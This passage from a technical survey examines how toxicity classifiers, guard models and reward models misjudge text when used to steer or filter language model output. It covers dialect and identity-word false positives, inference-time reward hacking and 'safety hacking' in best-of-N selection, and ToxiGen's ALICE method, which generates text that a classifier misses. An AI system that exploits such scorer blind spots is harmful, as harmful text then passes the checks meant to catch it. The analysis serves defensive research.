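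Some increase in the share of false positives is inevitable when an intervention works. Suppose Perspective flags 100 toxic continuations and 5 harmless ones. An intervention that removes 95 of the toxic ones and leaves the harmless ones alone reduces the total from 105 to 10, and half of the remaining 10 are false positives. Trying to lower the count further could mean removing mostly harmless text. The result for all three interventions together is very uncertain, because only three of the sampled texts scored above 0.75.

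Continuations that Perspective still flags after filtering often contain identity words. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all continuations from the unfiltered model and in 4.1% of those flagged, meaning that Perspective scored them above 0.5. After the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of flagged continuations. The share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 flagged continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

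Some errors seem to come from fragments of words. Welbl and colleagues print seven high-scoring examples from a model with both filters, and five contain the letters of a slur against Hispanic people inside a harmless word. One of the five, a beer review with the word "spiciness", scored 0.90. Another, an advertisement for music lessons that mentions "spiccato", a bowing technique, scored 0.95.

The human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. Agreement between annotators was only fair, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The instructions left several cases open, including sarcasm, neutral reports of crimes, quotations of toxic remarks and slurs that a minority group has reclaimed.

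### Lost coverage of groups and dialects

Welbl and colleagues also measured how well the models could still predict text about and by different groups, using loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity). The unfiltered model did about equally well on Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412), but models trained on filtered data did worse on the sentences about women. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans (3.46) better than those about European Americans (3.68). Filtering the training data harmed predictions for the Hispanic American sentences most, creating a disadvantage that the original model didn't have.

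For tweets, the original losses were 5.53 in African-American English and 4.77 in White-Aligned English, and filtering widened the gap. These coverage tests used models trained on filtered data, not models steered by PPLM. They support the claim that a classifier's errors pass into a language model, but the evidence that steering has this effect on a dialect comes mainly from Xu and colleagues.

Automatic scores and human ratings disagreed again when Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts. Perspective's figures are the chance of at least one toxic continuation, while the human figures are the average rating per text, where 0 is non-toxic and 1 is toxic.

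| Model | Perspective, African-American English | Perspective, White-Aligned English | Human rating, African-American English | Human rating, White-Aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 72% | 59% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictest training filter | 22% | 14% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective scored the model's text as more toxic after prompts in African-American English, with and without the filter. The human ratings show no clear difference between the dialects, but they could have missed a small one, given 100 texts per setting and standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04. A developer who relied on Perspective would conclude that the model needed stronger intervention for speakers of African-American English.

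Small changes in loss can also hide severe suppression. Welbl and colleagues prove that an output filter can't raise the loss per token by more than

−(1/n) · ln ε

where n is the length of the text in tokens and ε is the lowest probability with which the filter accepts a draft. If the filter accepts texts about female actors only once in 100 million tries, the loss on a 100-token text about them rises by at most 0.18 per token, which means that perplexity rises by about 20%. Such a filter could almost eliminate the subject from the model's output with little effect on the usual measure. A large increase in perplexity for one group is therefore evidence of bias, but a small one doesn't rule it out.

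### Swearing, banter and reclaimed slurs

Harmless swearing can also cause false alarms. SASS, a test set by Piedras and colleagues, has 250 sentences in ten categories, including one of harmless sentences meant to fool toxicity detectors. Perspective gave these an average score of 81%, while the researchers' own ratings averaged 5%. "It's so freaking crazy that he surfed a 40-foot wave" scored 67.2%. Perspective rated all 18 harmless sentences with swearwords as toxic. GPT-3, a much larger model, flagged 83% of them when given two examples in its prompt.

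Over the whole set, Perspective had an F1 score of 0.08 and GPT-3 had 0.61. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that are flagged. Perspective's low score is unsurprising because the set was designed to fool it. GPT-3's score is still below the 0.84 that a program would get by flagging every sentence, since Piedras and colleagues rated 72.4% of the sentences as toxic. On 1,000 tweets from a separate collection of hate speech, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.48 for Perspective and 0.52 for GPT-3.

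Sabadin and colleagues describe HateCheck, a 2021 test of four models, two of them commercial services. The models classified harmless profanity almost perfectly but were right about only 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. The results for swearing may differ from those in SASS because HateCheck tests for hate while Perspective scores toxicity, and a rude comment can be toxic by Perspective's definition without being hateful.

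Friendly insults cause a similar problem. In another study that Sabadin and colleagues cite, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) found that a widely used toxicity-scoring service rated many prominent American drag queens' accounts as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts. The drag queens used mock rudeness partly to help one another cope with real hostility.

### Audits of current guard and reward models

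Systems newer than Perspective still make errors of this kind. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four moderation systems (Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and OpenAI's moderation service) and four general language models on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five annotators from the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. None of the systems agreed reliably with the annotators, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. The moderation systems and the general models performed similarly.

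The comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems, because the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, and a guard model usually can't tell that from a single post. ShieldGemma's policy also names racial slurs, so flagging a reclaimed slur may follow that policy.

Whether a reclaimed slur appears in the user's prompt or the model's answer also matters for steering. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity and shouldn't write reclaimed slurs, even where members of a group can safely use them. By that standard, removing such a word from an answer is no loss. But a guiding model also processes the prompt. If it misclassifies a friendly greeting between members of a group as hateful, a method such as GeDi, which steers more strongly when the text so far looks toxic, will steer the whole answer too strongly.

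#### Errors in both directions

Current systems differ widely in how often they raise false alarms. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general language models and dedicated guard models on the same items from seven safety benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items, and both it and Mistral 7B flagged a person's harmless statement about themselves. OLMo 2 7B flagged only 10% of harmless items but missed 54% of harmful ones. The dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms than the general models, though several missed more harm outside the categories they were built for.

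Einbinder and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 8B to label their training data. The 85% figure doesn't apply directly to their labels, because they had revised the model's instructions by hand. Hu used one short instruction for every model and always listed "flag" as the first option, which may have encouraged some models to choose it. Still, the result is a reason to check a labelling model's false positives before using its labels to train a guide.

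The direction of error also varies between languages. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on a roughly even mix of safe and unsafe prompts in ten African languages. Nearly half of the guard models had F1 scores of 53.1% or less, about what random guessing would achieve. Llama Guard and WildGuard erred mostly by missing harmful prompts, while the other guards more often flagged harmless ones. The strongest commercial models made far fewer errors of both kinds. A language model wrote the prompts in English before translation, so they may differ from what people in those countries type, even though native speakers checked them.

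Azime and colleagues also found that models often failed to help with unsafe requests only because their answers in African languages were incomplete or incoherent. A test that counts every unhelpful answer as a refusal would make these models look safer than they are. Similarly, GeDi's poor continuations of African-American English can improve its score on a toxicity measure.

Sabadin and colleagues tested, in eleven languages, whether five open systems could separate harmful messages from harmless ones that look similar. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. The researchers also warn against reporting false positives alone, because a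 system that hardly recognises harm in a language will flag very little in it, and speakers of that language can then appear the most fairly treated.

Tests that average over a whole language may hide problems within it. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of moderation in Taiwan, notes that researchers generally evaluate guard models by language rather than by regional variety.

#### Reward models and dialect

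ARGS, FaRMA and LARA use reward models as guiding models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 examples, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. They translated the examples into African-American English using rules for grammar and spelling that speakers of the dialect had checked. All 17 models were worse at identifying the preferred answer in the translated examples, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

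Translating mainstream English into African-American English can cause a reward model to miss harm or to prefer an unnecessary refusal. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly preferred a refusal, but for the translated version, "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred an answer that gave a PIN. For a question about where to have a sick dog put down, another reward model preferred a supportive answer in the mainstream English version but a refusal in the African-American English version.

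All 17 models also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African-American English. Awkward translations may explain some of this gap, since speakers had rated text produced by the spelling rules as only moderately natural. On 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African-American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. These pairs aren't conclusive either, because they had no prompts and came mostly from social media.

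Steering with such a model would probably push answers towards mainstream English, but it isn't clear that users would mind. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African-American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that didn't. The lower accuracy is a clearer harm, because it makes the guide worse at recognising good answers for these users.

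None of these recent audits measured the output of a model steered token by token. They show that models that could be used for steering still have these blind spots, so a developer who steers with one should expect some of the damage that Xu and colleagues measured. The extent of that damage in a current base model is unknown.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Relabelling is the best-supported way to correct misjudged text, because Sap and colleagues' experiment shows that information about dialect changes the labels raters give. It wouldn't remove correlations that come from real abuse, and there is no direct evidence yet that a guide trained on the new labels steers better.

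Piedras and colleagues argue that averaging or majority voting hides the judgement of the people a remark targets. The 2022 study found that annotators' beliefs affected their ratings, which supports recruiting a wider range of annotators. Chance and Chang's results also show how far a system can depart from community judgement, but they used the community's labels to test systems, not to train them. Developers would still have to decide what to do when groups disagree. Liu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both dropped disputed comments, which removes the examples where a wider range of annotators could make the most difference.

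**Local training data.** Azime and colleagues trained a classifier with 270 million parameters on African material, and it did about as well as guard models up to 30 times larger. The test scenarios were new but came from the same process as the training data, which favours the new classifier. The training data also included many machine-generated examples without human labels, so the result is better evidence for using local material than for any particular choice of annotators. *LionGuard 2* (2025) reports a similar success with a classifier for Singapore, where people mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The classifier had a higher F1 score than commercial and open systems across 17 datasets, some local and some in general English.

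Debiased training methods try to stop a classifier from relying on misleading patterns without changing the labels. Xu and colleagues considered them promising but, citing work from 2021, still far from perfect. Jigsaw's simpler approach of adding harmless examples reduced the identity-word error, but mainly in short comments. Adjusting a classifier's confidence is not enough. Hu cut the general models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 using one correction per model, but this left the order of the scores unchanged. A classifier that ranks harmless African-American English as more toxic than a matched text will still do so after such a correction.

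**Written definitions.** Some guard models take a policy in their prompt, where developers can explain reclaimed language. Chance and Chang found that such definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. The definitions had no effect on systems without a policy in the prompt.

Weakening the steering by reducing ω is the only remedy here with direct evidence from a steered model, since it narrowed the gap between dialects in Xu and colleagues' GeDi experiment. It can't remove the threefold gap that GPT-2 had before steering, and it weakens the correction of text that really is toxic. Using a lower strength or a higher threshold for only one dialect has a similar drawback. Sabadin and colleagues point out that making a classifier less sensitive to a dialect also reduces its speakers' protection from abuse. Xu and colleagues didn't measure toxicity at each value of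 ω, so we can't tell from their results how much safety a developer would give up to narrow the gap.

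## Tests of what classifiers miss, and of optimising against them

Harmful text that a classifier misses is harder to study than harmless text it flags. People can notice and complain when their harmless text is flagged, but researchers usually find abuse by searching for slurs and swearwords, which the missed text often lacks. *TOXIGEN* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) instead used GPT-3 to write 274,186 test statements about 13 minority groups, half from toxic prompts and half from harmless ones. Of these statements, 98.2% contain no profanity or slur.

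### Harm without a warning word

One toxic statement describes people who were "bred to be good at sports and entertainment". Existing classifiers rated it harmless but flagged the harmless statement "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong". A classifier that relies on single words will misclassify both.

The statement about sports also depends on context. It would be harmless in an article about racehorses, but human raters could see on their form which group it was about. A guiding model receives the whole prefix, so it may have the same information, but it can use it only if it has learned from examples with context. Civil Comments is of limited help because annotators labelling a reply couldn't see the comment it answered. People also miss context. Annotators rated a generated statement thanking MGTOW ("Men Going Their Own Way") as non-toxic, probably because they didn't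 recognise the name as that of a misogynistic group. A classifier trained on their labels would learn the same mistake.

Some answers are harmful only when taken as a whole. Instructions for removing mould with a strong cleaning product can be accurate at every step and still be dangerous because they never mention opening a window. No single word is unsafe, so a guiding model would have to detect the omission and make the answer less likely to end without that warning. A classifier trained on rude comments has had no examples of such omissions.

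Classifiers also have little basis for judging text on a subject or in a language missing from their training data. ToxiGen, for instance, defines minority groups from an American perspective and has no category for caste. Azime and colleagues' results for African languages show how much accuracy can fall outside English.

### A classifier in the decoding loop

Most of ToxiGen consists of ordinary samples from GPT-3, but Hartvigsen and colleagues generated 14,174 of its statements with HateBERT, a hate-speech classifier, in the decoding loop. Their method, ALICE, steers GPT-3 by ranking possible continuations by a weighted sum of GPT-3's log-probability and the classifier's. The classifier pushed the text towards "harmless" after a toxic prompt, as it would in a safety system, and towards "toxic" after a harmless one. Human raters then judged the results.

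| | Ordinary sampling | With HateBERT in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts that led to toxic text | 68% | 40% |
| Average toxicity after toxic prompts, from 1 to 5 | 3.75 | 2.97 |
| Toxic texts that HateBERT missed | 27% | 59% |
| Harmless texts that HateBERT flagged | 11% | 16% |

The figures for toxic prompts come from 62 prompts, each continued with and without steering, and HateBERT's error rates come from a separate sample of 8,960 statements. Steering made the text less toxic, but HateBERT missed more than half of the toxic text written with its help. If the same error rates applied to the 62 prompts, toxic texts that HateBERT recognises would fall from about 50% to 17% of all continuations, while those it misses would rise from 18% to 24%. A developer who graded the system with HateBERT would see toxicity fall by two thirds, although the true reduction was about two fifths.

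This estimate is rough because it combines two samples. In the larger one, which didn't match the prompts, 67% of the steered texts from toxic prompts were toxic, compared with 58% of the ordinary ones. The reduction in toxicity is therefore uncertain, but the rise in the share of misses is based on far more text.

Three annotators rated each of the 792 statements in the test set. All three agreed on 55% of them, and at least two agreed on 93%. Annotators mistook 90.5% of these GPT-3 statements for human writing. They judged only 30% to be harmful, although half of the whole collection is labelled toxic. Hartvigsen and colleagues labelled each statement according to its prompt, and GPT-3 often wrote something harmless after a toxic prompt.

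### Choosing the answer that the score overrates

Hartvigsen and colleagues searched for a classifier's errors deliberately, but ordinary optimisation can expose them by accident. Suppose a program generates 100 answers and returns the one with the highest safety score. That answer may be the safest, or the one whose safety the score overestimates most. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth. They call the program's score the proxy reward and the quality people want the true reward. Over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, begins when stronger selection still raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

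Their main theorem, titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", states that as selection gets stronger, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. Despite the title, a decline is therefore not certain. The average can also keep rising, or fall at first and then recover.

As printed, the theorem covers any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the half of answers with the lowest proxy scores are unsafe, the next 40% are safe, the next 9% are unsafe and the top 1% are safe. Best-of-N then returns a safe answer 41% of the time at N = 1, 63% at N = 3, 29% at N = 25 and 63% again at N = 100, so the average true reward rises, falls and rises again. For best-of-N, the conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. A classifier with several blind spots may not meet that condition.

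Khalaf and colleagues use the turning point to decide how much selection to apply. Their method, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It replaces each proxy score with its percentile u, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The answer that best-of-N picks has a percentile with density N·u^(N−1), so the average true reward can peak only where

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

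where r(u) is the true reward at percentile u. The factor 1 + N ln u is negative below a percentile of e^(−1/N) and positive above it. That boundary is about the 90th percentile for N = 10 and the 99th for N = 100. Raising N moves probability from answers below the boundary to answers above it, and HedgeTune looks for the N at which this stops improving the true reward. The equation also holds at a low point, such as the one at N = 25 in the example, so a developer should check which kind of point the program has found.

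HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which draws one of N answers with probabilities proportional to e^(λ·score). In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong for the highest-scoring ones. Even when the error affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ achieved a true reward about 10% higher than plain best-of-N once N reached about 50.

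In a more realistic test, small reward models were trained on preferences from AlpacaRM, an established reward model that served as the true reward. When over-optimisation occurred, tuning with HedgeTune kept the true reward at its peak. When a small model's scores conflicted with AlpacaRM's throughout, the best setting was no selection. HedgeTune can only correct errors that the source of the true scores doesn't share, so calibrating it for a harm that a classifier misses requires judges who recognise that harm.

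### How much selection a base model needs

A base model that often gives good answers needs less selection. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this with a coverage coefficient, C. If the target is the base model's own distribution restricted to safe answers, C equals 1 divided by the base model's share of safe answers. That is 1.25 for a model that is 80% safe and 100 for one that is 1% safe. A low C means good coverage. They prove that, once N is large enough, best-of-N falls short of the target's average true reward by at most a constant times

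R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N·ε²)

where R is the largest possible reward and ε² is the score's average squared error on the base model's answers. The part divided by N shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The square root grows because best-of-N can make any single answer up to N times as likely, which magnifies errors on rare answers. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the loss really does grow with N, and where even the best choice of N does worse than another method could.

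Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, multiplies each answer's probability by an amount proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. Its guarantee doesn't get worse as N increases. They tested it on mathematics and chemistry questions. With the smallest of four reward models, choosing the best of 8,192 answers lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini on school mathematics by 5.6%, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, the two methods raised accuracy by 13.1% and 12.4% respectively. Many of the differences between the methods weren't statistically significant, and the tests measured accuracy, not safety.

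### When the safety check is imperfect too

Many systems use one model to rank answers for quality and another to check them for safety, and both can be wrong. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied a program that generates N answers, discards those that fail a safety filter and returns the remaining one with the highest reward. They call it safety hacking when the returned answer passed the filter but is unsafe.

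How often this happens depends on more than the filter's error rate. Suppose 1% of the base model's answers are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. The program then returns an unsafe answer 63% of the time at N = 100 and 99% of the time at N = 500. Wachi and colleagues prove that this probability approaches 1 as N grows whenever unsafe answers increasingly dominate the highest reward scores, however few of them pass the filter.

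The test used 714 harmful prompts and 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5 7B, an instruction-following model. The table gives the share of returned answers that a separate classifier, from the HarmBench safety benchmark, labelled unsafe.

| Safety filter | Reward model | N = 1 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% |

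With Llama Guard at N = 256, 1.6% of the returned answers were unsafe because only unsafe answers had passed the filter. In the other failures, the reward model ranked an unsafe answer above the safe ones. This happened in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. Selecting from more answers therefore made the system less safe with one reward model and safer with the other, even though the filter and the answers were the same.

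The rise with ShieldGemma is about 2.7 percentage points, but its size is uncertain because the two rates have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. All these figures measure disagreement between a filter and the HarmBench classifier, so they leave out any harm that both miss.

Wachi and colleagues propose limiting how far the program may drift from a random choice among the answers that pass. They measure drift by the χ² divergence, the average squared relative change in an answer's probability. If κ is the unsafe share of the answers that pass, the probability P of returning an unsafe one satisfies

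|P − κ| ≤ √( χ² · κ(1 − κ) )

If every answer's probability changes by 10%, χ² is 0.01, and with κ at 9.1%, P can be at most 12%. At χ² = 1 the bound is about 38%, more than twice the highest rate in the experiment, so the guarantee is only useful for very small drift. It also doesn't identify the unsafe answers that passed, so it can't bring P below κ.

Their method for limiting drift, constrained pessimistic sampling, uses the same kind of weighting as InferenceTimePessimism. In a simulation where 1% of unsafe answers passed the filter, plain selection returned an unsafe answer almost every time at N = 8,192, while the limited version's rate stayed at about 2%. With Skywork, however, the limited version returned unsafe answers more often than plain selection did (8.7% against 6.8%), because it relied less on a reward model that happened to give higher scores to safe answers.

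### From whole answers to single tokens

These theorems don't directly cover token-by-token steering, because Wachi and colleagues exclude methods that make choices step by step. They suspect that repeatedly steering towards a high score could amplify a filter's errors more than choosing among independent answers would, but they have no result showing this.

The amount of optimisation can still be compared. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was. For the Bayes product there is a similar limit if the scores are consistent in Rohatgi and colleagues' sense, meaning that they are exact for some definition of acceptable text. If the base model has a probability V₀ of producing text that meets this definition, steering at a strength of ω ≥ 1 can make an answer at most

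(1/V₀)^ω

times as likely. For ω = 1, the factors at successive tokens cancel until only the final score divided by V₀ remains. At higher strengths, the rescaling at each step can only lower the result. With V₀ = 0.8, the limit is 1.25 at ω = 1, about 2 at ω = 3 and about 800 at ω = 30. Moderate Bayes steering of a mostly safe model is thus much weaker optimisation than choosing the best of 256 answers, while very strong steering can exceed it.

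Real scores aren't consistent, so small errors can build up over a long answer and push its probability past this limit. The limit also doesn't apply to DExperts, because it multiplies by odds instead of probabilities.

A system that steers only for safety also lacks the second score that caused most of the failures in Wachi and colleagues' experiment. Methods that combine helpfulness and harm scores, such as LARA, are closer to that setting. With a single score, steering favours a harmful answer over a harmless one only if the guiding model rates the harmful one higher. At ω = 1, steering barely favours an answer scored 0.95 over one scored 0.90, but at ω = 30 it favours the higher-scored answer by a factor of five. Threshold rules are less exposed because they don't rank the tokens that pass.

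The ToxiGen experiment is the closest direct evidence, since ALICE applied a classifier while GPT-3 was writing, and the share of toxic text that the classifier missed doubled. But the experiment tested only one steering strength, so it can't show whether harm rises again as steering gets stronger. In Chittepu and colleagues' tests, controlled decoding kept getting safer as its strength increased, although the graders came from the same research group as the training data. Human raters who know what the guiding model tends to miss could judge answers at several strengths to settle the question.

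### Ways to limit the damage

Steering at lower strength reduces over-optimisation but also removes less of the harm that the guiding model recognises. The coverage result suggests setting the strength according to how often the base model is already safe. A model that gives safe outputs 80% of the time needs little selection, so high strength adds risk for little benefit. HedgeTune can set the strength more precisely if trustworthy true scores are available.

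**Dissimilar classifiers.** Suppose two classifiers each miss 20% of harmful text. If their errors are independent, only 4% gets past both, but if they have the same blind spots, 20% does. ToxiGen allows a rough check of how much two classifiers' blind spots overlap. It used a method called ALICE to generate statements that HateBERT would tend to misclassify. HateBERT's AUC, the probability that it scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance), fell from 0.72 on ordinary samples to 0.44 on the ALICE statements. The AUC of another classifier, ToxDectRoBERTa, fell only from 0.65 to 0.59. Most of the weakness that ALICE exploited was therefore specific to HateBERT, but ToxDectRoBERTa was barely better than chance on these statements, so adding it would give little protection.

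The result also depends on how the scores are combined. If one classifier gives an insult a clean score of 0.9 and another gives it 0.2, the average is 0.55, which still leaves the insult far too likely. Using the lower score corrects the error but also lets either classifier suppress harmless text. If each wrongly flags 5% of harmless text, the pair can flag up to 10%, and some of that may be ordinary writing in a minority dialect. Khalaf and colleagues report mixed success for ensembles of reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in the title of a 2023 paper, cited by Huang and colleagues, that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

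**Retraining on the errors.** Hartvigsen and colleagues trained both classifiers further on ToxiGen and tested them on ToxiGen's human-checked portion and on three collections of mostly human-written text. The table gives the AUC before and after this training.

| Test set | HateBERT | ToxDectRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, human-checked | 0.57 → 0.96 | 0.57 → 0.93 |
| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.65 → 0.70 |
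| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 → 0.67 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.49 → 0.54 |

Retraining nearly eliminated the errors on text like the new examples but helped much less elsewhere. It may also have created new false positives, because the training labels came from the prompts. In the sample of 8,960 statements, 42% of the ordinary samples from toxic prompts were not toxic according to annotators, yet the classifiers learned to flag such statements. Human labels would reduce this problem, except where annotators miss the harm, as they did with MGTOW. A retrained classifier also needs to be searched for errors again, since steering will favour any text the classifier still overrates.

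Steering multiplies the base model's probabilities, so safety training that makes the base model rarely produce an insult limits the damage when the guiding model misses it. In the three-token example, steering couldn't bring the chance of an insult below 28.6%. If safety training had first moved nine tenths of the missed insult's probability to the harmless word, that minimum would have been 2.9%. Safety training and steering work best together when they fail on different text. If the base model learned safety from the same annotators or reward model as the guiding model, it may be most likely to produce the harm that the guiding model misses.
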